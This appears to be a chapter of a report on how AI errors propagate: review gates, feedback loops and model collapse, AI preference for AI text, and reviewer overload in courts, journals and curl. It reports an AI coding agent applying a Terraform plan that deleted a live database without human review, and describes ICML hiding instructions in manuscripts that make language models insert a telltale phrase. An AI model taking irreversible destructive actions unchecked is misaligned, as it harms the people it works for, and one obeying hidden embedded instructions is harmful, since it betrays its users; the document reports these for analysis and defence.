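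The approval must also control the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the program continues, from a gate connected to the point of execution. The office can test this by rejecting a harmless item and checking that no order goes out.

### A false diagnosis in a patient's record

In 2025, a healthy man in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the invitation resulted from a summary by Annie, an AI tool that helps medical practices process incoming documents. The man had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and listed diabetes, probable heart disease and a set of medicines. It also gave the address of an invented "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

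Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that the practice requires a person to review every document before filing it. In this case, the reviewer noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The false diagnosis presumably led to the invitation, although nobody has confirmed the link.

The failure was therefore in the hand-off from the reviewer to the patient's record. The software let the summary through uncorrected even though the reviewer had found it was wrong. A gate that tied approval to one exact version would probably have stopped it, because the version with the known error would not have been approved. Jarmak describes a similar rule for code, in which a failed version stays failed and any correction counts as a new version that needs its own check. A simpler program could also have held the summary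 because it named a hospital that does not exist.

A nurse noticed the error by chance when questioning the diagnosis at a routine blood test. The patient then traced it to its source through the label "generated by Annie AI".

### A deleted database

The second incident, from early 2026, involved an action that was much harder to undo. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was setting up a second website with Claude Code. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a written description. Terraform first lists the changes it would make, then makes them in a separate step.

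In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he was working on a new laptop and wanted the two sites to share part of their infrastructure to save money. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against sharing. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on the laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It deleted the live network, services and database, including two and a half years of records and the database's recovery snapshots.

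The hand-off failed between Terraform's two steps, listing the planned changes and applying them. In a passage quoted in the discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), Grigorev explains that he let Claude Code run both steps instead of reading the list himself. The list was meant to give a person the chance to object, but nothing made the agent wait for someone to review it before applying the changes.

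A person who read the list and saw the production database marked for deletion would very likely have stopped. A more reliable check would not depend on anyone remembering to do it. For example, the agent's account could lack permission to delete databases, so that the second step fails until a person approves it from another account. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also mentions the lack of backup validation. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery where a failure can't reach it, which rules out relying on a backup that the same agent can delete.

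### Limiting the rate and recalling the output

Some errors will pass every check, so the damage depends on how fast the pipeline acts and how soon somebody stops it. A program that sends 600 letters an hour will send 1,200 wrong ones if nobody notices the mistake for two hours. With a limit of 50 an hour, it will send 100. The limit also delays correct letters, since 1,000 then take 20 hours to send instead of less than two. It makes most sense for actions that are difficult to reverse and rarely urgent.

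A pipeline can also include a circuit breaker, which stops it after repeated failures. In a separate test by Elina, a circuit breaker stopped a persistently failing agent every time and never stopped a healthy pipeline. In the six workflows, however, it carried over failures from earlier trials and made the gates too strict, which caused 22 of the 35 false alarms. An automatic stop therefore needs a clear rule for when it resets.

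After stopping the pipeline, the organisation has to find everything the error has affected. The longer this takes, the more there is to find. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step of a process, agents had produced an average of one round of work based on it. By the sixth step, the average was 3.9 rounds.

Older software errors in the NHS show how large a recall can become. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) mentions a coding error in a heart-risk calculator that affected 270,000 people, and a 2018 document-system error after which staff had to review thousands of documents by hand. *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) reports that when GP practices made mistakes registering patients, and some people were not invited to cancer and other screening as a result, the health service was able to write to everyone affected. AI caused none of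 these errors, but a recall of AI output also needs a list of the people or files affected.

The "used in" field of a structured record provides such a list. Suppose the office discovers that a wrong exchange rate has been in use for four weeks and has affected 60 of 4,000 reports. With the record, it can find those 60 and recheck them in 60 hours, but without it the reviewers might have to check all 4,000, which would take the whole team nearly 27 weeks. Searching for the wrong rate would miss every report that contains only a total calculated from it. If the office has kept the messages between its programs, it may be able to rebuild the missing links, as Xie and colleagues' system does from old logs.

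## Keeping AI output from returning as input

An AI system's output can become input for the same system or another one. An error that has passed every check then comes back as data, often with nothing to show that a machine produced it. This can happen when developers train a later model on the output, when an AI search tool finds it, or when AI decisions determine which data an organisation collects.

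### Three loops

In the training loop, a later model learns from an earlier one's output. Suppose the office's human-written reports underestimate repair costs by 2% on average. The office trains a drafting program on them, and the program's reports underestimate costs by 2.2%. Staff file these in the same archive, and a year later the office trains a new version on it. The first program adds bias by exaggerating a pattern in its data, and the added bias stays in the archive because the two kinds of report are mixed together. Nobody would notice a change from 2% to 2.2% among the ordinary errors in cost estimates.

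The search loop can repeat an error without any model being retrained. An AI search tool takes a wrong figure from an AI-written page, and a website publishes an article based on the tool's answer. The next search finds two pages that agree. Bias enters if the tool ranks AI-written pages too highly, and again when it counts a copy as independent confirmation. Each pass looks like good practice because the answer cites a source that does contain the figure.

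In the decision loop, the records may all be true, but bias enters through the choice of where to look. For example, suppose 10% of restaurants in both the North and South districts of a city would fail a hygiene inspection. Inspectors visit 100 in each district and, by chance, find 12 failures in North and 8 in South. If a program divides the next 200 visits in proportion to the failures found, North gets 120 and South gets 80. On average, inspectors then find 12 and 8 failures again, which seems to confirm that North is worse. If the program instead divides visits in proportion to the square of the failures, North gets 138 visits, then 167, then 192 over the next three rounds.

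The city could discover its mistake by comparing rates, since 12 failures in 120 visits and 8 in 80 are both 10%. A lender has a harder problem, because it has no record of whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) mentions a similar effect in recommendation systems, where a system optimised only for accuracy can neglect minority groups, whose members then stop using the platform.

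### A formula for long-run bias

In the training loop, let b be the bias of human-made data and B the bias of the whole training set. A share s of the training set is machine-made, and each pass through a model multiplies the bias by k. The next training set then has a bias of

(1 − s) × b + s × k × B

This has the same form as the gain equation for a chain, except that the output returns to the stage that produced it. The bias stops changing when this expression equals B, which gives

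long-run bias = b × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − sk)

provided that sk is below 1. The table shows the bias of the training set as a multiple of the original when k is 1.1.

| Machine-made share | After 1 turn | After 10 turns | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.86 | 10 |

In the long run, the office's 2% bias would become 3.3% if 80% of the archive were machine-made, and 20% if 90% were. The difference is large because sk rises from 0.88 to 0.99, so almost all the bias returns on every turn. No single turn raises the bias by more than 9%, and at a 90% share it takes 69 turns to get halfway from 2% to 20%. That would take 69 years for a model that the office retrains once a year, but about ten weeks for a system that learns from its own output every day.

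The formula is linear, so it fails at the extremes. It treats k as constant however large the bias becomes, although a share, for example, cannot exceed 100%. If sk is 1 or more, the formula predicts that the model's bias will grow without limit, whereas in practice it eventually reaches a ceiling or somebody intervenes. The formula also predicts no bias if the human-made data have none, even though a model can add bias of its own.

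### When feedback amplifies bias

Taori and Hashimoto analysed the case where each pass adds bias instead of multiplying it. They proved that if a model's output always differs in bias from its training data by at most δ, later models can differ in bias from the human-made data by at most δ ÷ (1 − s), where s is the machine-labelled share of new data. This limit is 2δ when s is 50% and 5δ when s is 80%.

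The size of δ depends partly on how a model chooses its answers. Suppose that two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and that nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the most likely label will call them all nurses. If it instead chooses labels at random, in the proportions it has learned, it will call two thirds of them nurses, which preserves the overall share even though it will often be wrong about individuals.

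In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, half the pictures in a set showed dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when machines labelled half the new pictures, and by 0.8 points when they labelled 80%. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, because the training set was growing. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed the increase in bias.

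The results were much worse for pictures of activities such as cooking, where people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female. The first model, trained only on human labels, predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, this rose to 95% or 97%, depending on the machine-labelled share. Most of the increase therefore came before any output returned as input. If bias means distance from an even split, the first model doubled it from 20 points to 40, so k is 2 and sk is at least 1. The formula then gives no long-run value, and the measured bias approached its maximum.

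The way a model generates text also matters. The average number of quotation marks in the output of GPT-2, an early language model, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when it searched for the most likely wording, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled words at random from the likely ones. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

### Model collapse and the case for keeping real data

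Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality that occurs when models learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and others introduced the concept, and their 2024 paper made it a widespread concern. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites that paper for the finding that repeated training erodes diversity and the tails of the data, which contain the rare cases.

Rare cases can disappear even if every model reproduces its data without bias. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and each model learns only from 1,000 documents that the previous one wrote. The chance that the first model's 1,000 documents never mention the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the disease has disappeared, no later model can learn about it. After five rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73%.

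This assumes that each new set replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in practice data accumulate. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. Error on test stories rose with every round when the new set replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the new set to the existing data. A growing set made up entirely of synthetic stories still led to worse models, so the benefit did not come just from having more data.

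They also explained the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old in each round, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If data accumulate, round n adds 1/n² as much error as the first round, and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the first round's error.

The experiments are less reassuring about rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the later faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so those stories probably contained fewer oddities than human writing.

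Keeping earlier data also only slows the growth of a systematic bias. Suppose k is 1.1 and each round produces a batch of the same size. The tenth training set would have 1.21 times the original bias if the office kept all earlier data, and 2.36 times if each batch replaced the last.

Later papers differ on how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides, including cases where careful use of synthetic data helped. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and others in which collapse persisted even when real data was mixed with synthetic data, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion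 Models* (2026), a model remained stable when 90% of its data in every round was fresh real data.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a series of models avoids collapse if its error stays within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error well above that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. If a model's error levelled off well above that baseline, it would count as collapse only under the second definition. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* adds that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

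An organisation should keep its original data and continue adding to it, though this may not prevent every error. It should also test rare cases separately. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes language models that remain fluent while losing facts, which someone who only reads the output could easily miss.

### How much of the web is AI-written

About half of new English-language web articles are mostly AI-written, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing firm. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 articles and averaged the results. The share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and was 49.9% a year later. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written at least part of about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the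 internet more uniform*.

The share of all existing pages is lower, since many are older than ChatGPT. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 24% of pages in all languages in August. Both studies used the same web archive and main detector, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors, weighted the results to represent the whole archive and left out pages with very little text. The gap between the two estimates shows how much they depend on such choices.

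Detectors have other weaknesses. Graphite did not test its three detectors on AI drafts that a person had later edited. Each detector flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and on average they missed fewer than 2% of articles that AI models had written from a summary. Visokay and colleagues found that another detector recognised only 15% of AI text in a test in languages other than English.

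False alarms also make a detector less useful for sorting an archive. If 20 of 1,000 documents are machine-made, and the detector catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1.8% of the human-written ones, nearly half its flags will be wrong.

The formula gives an estimate of how much the web's current composition might matter. If a training set were 24% machine-made, the long-run bias would be 3% above the original with k at 1.1, and 46% above it with k at 2. These estimates are rough, because developers select and weight web pages before using them, and AI-written text is not necessarily biased.

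### Whether AI systems favour AI-written text

The search loop depends less on how much AI text exists than on how often machines choose it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose an item based on the descriptions. They showed each pair in both orders. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4.

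| | Language models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The difference suggests that the models responded to something other than quality as people judge it. But only 13 research assistants provided the human choices, six for each type of item, and the models are now old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film descriptions, people and models chose the AI version about equally often.

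In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether models favoured their own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's overall appeal and the model's general preference for AI writing. This difference could be due to chance, and a true difference much above four points is unlikely. A company therefore can't assume that using one firm's model to write and another's to choose will remove the preference for AI writing. Żatuchin also found that the order of the descriptions decided about 40% of choices in a typical test, so anyone who uses a model to choose should try both orders.

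Retrievers, the programs that find passages for a search tool, can show a similar preference. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained on examples of relevant passages favoured the AI versions in all 70 comparisons, although nine of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences.

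Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on relevance examples, and all three shifted towards AI text. They argue that the passages people mark as relevant also tend to read more predictably, as AI text does, so a retriever learns to favour the style along with the content. But the link between predictability and ranking was weak. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that predictability did not adequately explain the preference, and that training on one human-written collection shifted retrievers towards human text. Both papers suggest that the preference comes from training, so developers may be able to reduce it. Huang and colleagues reduced it by balancing the style of the training examples, and separately by removing the part of the retriever's scoring associated with that style.

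Live search tools show less AI text than these experiments might suggest. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the tools' cited sources as AI-generated. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports a Graphite study in which AI had written 14% of the articles that Google ranked and 18% of those that two chatbots cited.

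These shares are well below half, but search tools also return articles from before ChatGPT, so the figures do not show that the tools avoid AI text. Links between sites may help keep AI text out of search results, because search engines tend to rank well-connected sites higher. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, compared with 27.5% from the least-connected. A company's internal archive usually has no such links, so a retriever's bias toward AI text could have more effect there.

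### Procedures for breaking the loops

Machine-made material is easiest to identify when it is produced, so the provenance of each record should include who or what produced it, the date, and whether a reviewer corrected it. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked their system's translations because they worried about training on them later. For an archive without such marks, the date helps, since text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is very likely human-written.

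The office also needs a human-made reference set that no program can change. Part of it can consist of old reports, but it should also include new evidence from outside the loop, such as repair invoices and measurements. The office can then estimate k by comparing the bias of a program's reports with the bias of the data it learned from. If it will accept a long-run bias of at most r times the original, the largest safe machine-made share is

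s = (r − 1) ÷ (rk − 1)

For r = 1.25, this is 67% if k is 1.1, but only 29% if k is 1.5.

For the search loop, the office should count copies of one source once. Suppose a figure of 9,000 pallets held at the Leeds warehouse appears on five web pages, and four of them take it from the same AI-written article. The office then has two sources, or one if the fifth page also copied the article. Signs of copying include identical wording, a shared unusual mistake and a common citation. A page that gives no origin for a figure should not count as confirmation. The office should also exclude its search tool's answers from the documents the tool can search.

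After every turn, the office should measure outcomes for each group and compare them with the reference set, not just with the previous turn. If the errors in individual cost estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the office would need to check about 15,000 estimates to detect the first turn's change in the archive, from 2% to 2.16%, but only about 220 to detect the full change to 3.3%. It should report each group separately because biases can cancel out in an average. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, predictions became more female for activities where most subjects were women, and more male where most were men.

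In the decision loop, some of the data must come from choices the program did not make. The city could assign 40 of its 200 inspections at random and compare the failure rates in the two districts. A lender could approve low-limit loans for a small random sample of the applicants its program would refuse. The lender would lose money on those who did not repay, but it would find out whether the program was right about the rest.

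## Limiting what courts, journals and software projects must review

Outsiders decide how much material courts, scientific journals and open-source software projects receive, so these institutions can't reduce their workload as easily as an office that can order fewer reports when its reviewers fall behind. With AI, sending material takes almost no effort, but the recipient still has to do the work of checking it.

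### The sender's minutes and the recipient's minutes

Suppose a report of a security flaw takes ten hours to write by hand or ten minutes with AI, and the recipient needs an hour to check it either way.

| | Sender's time | Recipient's time | Recipient's minutes per sender's minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 600 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.1 |
| With AI | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 |

In a 40-hour week, one person can write four reports without AI, and the recipient needs four hours to check them all. With AI, the same person can send 240, which would take six full-time reviewers the whole week to check.

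AI also makes guessing worthwhile by reducing the time it takes to write a report. If a valid report earns $500 and a guess has a 1% chance of being valid, each guess earns $5 on average. Someone who spends 10 hours writing a report by hand would make 50 cents an hour, while someone who spends 10 minutes using AI would make $30 an hour. If each report takes an hour to check, the recipient spends an average of 100 hours to find one real flaw.

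### Courts

A language model can invent a case citation for a legal brief in seconds, and the judge and the other party then have to search for a case that does not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database misses any fake that nobody noticed, and part of the increase may come from judges looking harder.

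Judges have mostly responded case by case. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (Volokh, 2026) quotes a New York ruling against a lawyer who said she checked citations by hand. The court fined her $2,500 and pointed out that a manual check would have exposed each fake at once. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

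General rules on AI use in court filings vary. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring certificates about AI use but decided against it. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses.

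Reported cases have kept rising despite these measures. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. There might have been more without the penalties, but there is no comparison group to test this. The penalties are modest. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in only 158 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If checking the citations in a brief takes an hour that a lawyer could bill at $300, a $3,000 penalty outweighs the saving only if the chance of paying it is above 10%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation may matter more than the fine.

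Courts could catch many of these errors with a simple program. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases. A program could catch the first two types by looking up each citation in a legal database and searching the decision for each quotation, but someone would still have to read the decision to find misleading descriptions. The program must search the actual records, because AI research tools also invent material. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that put the rate at 17% to 33% for tools that retrieve legal documents before answering.

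Courts also have more cases to handle. From 2005 to 2022, people representing themselves took part in 9.5% to 12.1% of non-prisoner federal civil cases each year, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share was 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Compared with 2019, there were 62% more cases with a self-represented party and 3% fewer cases in which every party had a lawyer.

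Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a case. The share containing AI-written text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026, and the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. They also counted docket entries, which record each motion, response, order and hearing. By mid-2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, and the cases did not finish any sooner.

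The study is descriptive and cannot establish that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to AI at the same time. It also does not show that the new cases are worse. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end, so the new filers probably include many people with real claims who could not afford a lawyer. Making filing harder would turn some of them away.

### Journals and conferences

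Wang and colleagues collected evidence of the same pressure in science. Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and much of the increase was in manuscripts that a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. At the ICLR conference, annual growth in submissions rose from 25% to 59%, which shortens the time they take to double from about three years to a year and a half.

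It is less certain how much of this growth AI caused. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that researchers who adopted language models produced 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive. Renault and others replied that the method identifies adopters by their first paper with signs of AI use, and so tends to pick out researchers whose output is already rising. In their simulations, the method found similar increases even when AI had no effect.

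Reviewers use AI as well. One study cited by Wang and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers that received such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that did not. In 2026 the AAAI conference officially gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review within 24 hours, alongside the human reviews. The AI reviews included no score or recommendation.

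More reviews do not necessarily mean more verification. In another experiment, researchers edited 133 published papers so that the evidence no longer supported some of the claims. The automated reviewers they tested gave these versions about the same scores as versions with harmless edits.

Some conferences limit submissions or require authors to review other papers, and many restrict how reviewers may use AI. The ICML conference tested whether reviewers kept their promise not to use language models. It hid text in manuscripts instructing models to insert a telltale phrase into their reviews, checked the matches by hand and penalised the reviewers concerned. In tests of a similar method, the marker appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews. The method works best while reviewers don't know about it, since those who do can remove the hidden text.

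There is little evidence on whether such rules reduce the load. Wang and colleagues report that detected AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Limits on submissions should reduce the number of papers more directly, but Wang and colleagues report no measurements of their effect.

### Security reports to curl

The clearest before-and-after record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that many other programs include. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, he counted 477 reports, about six a month, of which 73 (15.4%) were real vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from about $500 to almost $5,000.

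AI then brought a flood of long, plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He tried shaming them publicly too, which helped, but not enough.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports. The project wrote in its new policy that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems (TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). It also moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake but did not bring back the rewards.

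| | During the bounty (earlier average) | Spring 2026, without rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 6 a month | More than 1 a day |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15.4% | About 15–16% |
| Confirmed per month | About 1 | About 5 |
| Not confirmed per month | About 5 | About 25 |

The last two rows follow from the first two, counting 30 reports a month for 2026.

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The team was still busier than before. A report that turns out not to be a vulnerability may describe an ordinary bug or unclear documentation, and someone has to investigate it to find out. Stenberg said he spent almost all his days on security reports. In June, his weekly summary listed 18 vulnerabilities waiting to be announced.

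Ending the bounty probably discouraged some guessing. In his summary of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, though he thought it too early to draw conclusions and was already seeing new junk. But the lasting rise in quality may be due more to better AI tools. Stenberg ran a poll and found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, where curl's decision could not have caused it.

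Filtering out bad submissions does not protect other recipients from getting more good ones than they can review. A software project can safely reject a report of a fabricated flaw, but ignoring a real one leaves its users exposed.

### What each rule does, and whom it excludes

| Rule | Effect on careless senders | Who may lose out unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Limits each person's volume | Productive authors, and juniors whose senior co-author has used up the allowance |
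| Fee or refundable deposit | Makes each guess cost money | People with little money or no means of paying from their country |
| Identity and reputation | Makes it harder to return after a ban | Newcomers, and people who need to stay anonymous |
| Required evidence | Moves work back to the sender | People who have found a real problem but can't reproduce it |
| Disclosure of AI use | Very little if nobody can verify it | Honest users, especially those who need AI to write in a second language |
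| Penalties | Makes carelessness risky | People representing themselves who did not know that AI invents cases |
| Automatic screening | Stops items before a person reads them | People whose writing or work resembles what the program rejects |

A small deposit can be enough to stop guessing. In the earlier example, a guess was worth $5 on average. If the sender also loses a $10 deposit whenever the report is wrong, each guess loses about $5 on average. A careful newcomer who is right half the time still gains $245 on average. Without a reward, however, that newcomer would lose $5 on average, so deposits fit paid schemes better than volunteer projects. A fee that everyone pays is less targeted. Federal courts charge $405 to open a civil case, about double the median in state courts, and self-represented filings rose anyway. That is weak evidence against fees, because courts can waive the charge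 for people who cannot afford it.

Reputation rules don't burden established contributors, but someone with no record can never build one if the recipient reads only reports from people it knows. A project with 50 hours a week for checking could reserve ten for first-time senders, chosen at random. Caps also depend on knowing who each sender is, since a person with five accounts gets five allowances.

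Asking for evidence is usually the fairest place to start, because it depends on the submission rather than the person. A software project can require a working reproduction, a short program that triggers the flaw. If 60 of every 100 reports fail when a machine runs the attached program, reviewers have 40 left to examine. The rule works only if the recipient runs the evidence. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a checklist, and authors could pass the check by inventing justifications. A working reproduction also doesn't prove that a flaw is a security vulnerability. In the week covered by Stenberg's summary of 11 April 2026, curl confirmed one vulnerability among seven reports, and he noted that recent reports often described real behaviour that was "just bugs". A good project would therefore accept an incomplete report from someone who can explain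 what they saw, although it might check it later.

Rules against AI use are harder to justify. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. A ban would have kept the project from receiving those reports. In science, some of the largest estimated increases in output were among researchers who find it hard to write in English. AI detectors are also more likely to wrongly flag these researchers' writing as AI-generated.

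A detector's results also depend on its settings. In NeurIPS's 2026 check of 969 position papers, a detector gave 28.2% of them the maximum AI score when it analyzed each document as a whole. When it analyzed 100-word passages, only 12.7% received a high-confidence result. The change in setting therefore moved about 150 papers to a different category. Authors can check and dispute the result of an automated citation lookup, but they have no good way to disprove a detector's score.

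Penalties work best when the sender could easily have avoided the error and has something to lose, as with a lawyer who cites an invented case. The Fifth Circuit has said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction on one lawyer if she had been more forthcoming. An anonymous account with no reputation meets neither condition. For people representing themselves, an automatic warning before filing that lists any citations that could not be found would prevent more harm than a fine afterwards.

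### Whether peer review will collapse

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that when reviewers cannot verify most claims, they rely on proxies that are easier to judge, such as polished writing or a small improvement on a standard test. Authors then have more reason to work on the proxies than on the science, which the paper treats as a worse problem than delay.

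Their model starts from

verification pressure = number of claims × cost of verifying each ÷ verification capacity

Checking takes more work when the evidence is less decisive. A long proof can take months to check but settle the question, while a noisy experiment may leave it open. If the pressure is 1 or less, reviewers check everything. Above 1, they check a share equal to 1 ÷ pressure, which is Gan's formula without any machine checking.

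The model treats a paper's score as its true quality plus an error that shrinks as verification increases. This gives

correlation between score and quality = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − checked share)² × r)

where r is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true quality. In a mature field, where papers differ little in real merit, r is large and scores are less reliable.

Authors divide their effort between careful work and polish. Polish pays only if reviewers don't verify the paper, so its average value is (1 − checked share) × γ, where γ (gamma) is its value in an unverified paper. Authors stop doing careful work altogether if

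(1 − checked share) × γ ≥ value of the first unit of careful work

In the table below, r is 1, γ is 16 and the first unit of careful work is worth 10. These numbers are invented.

| Verification pressure | Checked share | Correlation between score and quality | Average value of polish | Careful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | All effort |
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 8 | At least some |
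| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 12 | None |
| 10 | 10% | 0.74 | 14.4 | None |

At a pressure of 4, scores still track quality fairly well, even though authors no longer have a reason to be careful. You and colleagues therefore warn that a conference's good reputation may only reflect a time when it had fewer papers to verify. They call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if capacity stays fixed while the number of claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially.

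You et al. assume that reviewers verify some papers and judge the rest by proxies, but their formula for the correlation treats every paper as a blend of the two. If each paper is either verified or not, the term (1 − checked share) should not be squared, and the correlation at a pressure of 4 is 0.76 instead of 0.80. Overload is therefore slightly more harmful than they calculate, but the condition for collapse is unchanged.

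An excess of claims is not enough to meet that condition. If γ were 8 in the example, polish would never be worth more than 8, and authors would still do some careful work even if reviewers verified nothing. The argument therefore depends on how much an author can gain from appearance alone, which You and colleagues do not measure. Wang and colleagues cite evidence in both directions. An automated system produced 166 complete papers, but reviews of 140 of them gave an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 11.4% averaged at least six. However, rewriting papers to suit an AI reviewer, without changing their evidence, raised their scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Polish may become much more valuable if AI reviewers start to decide which papers a conference accepts.

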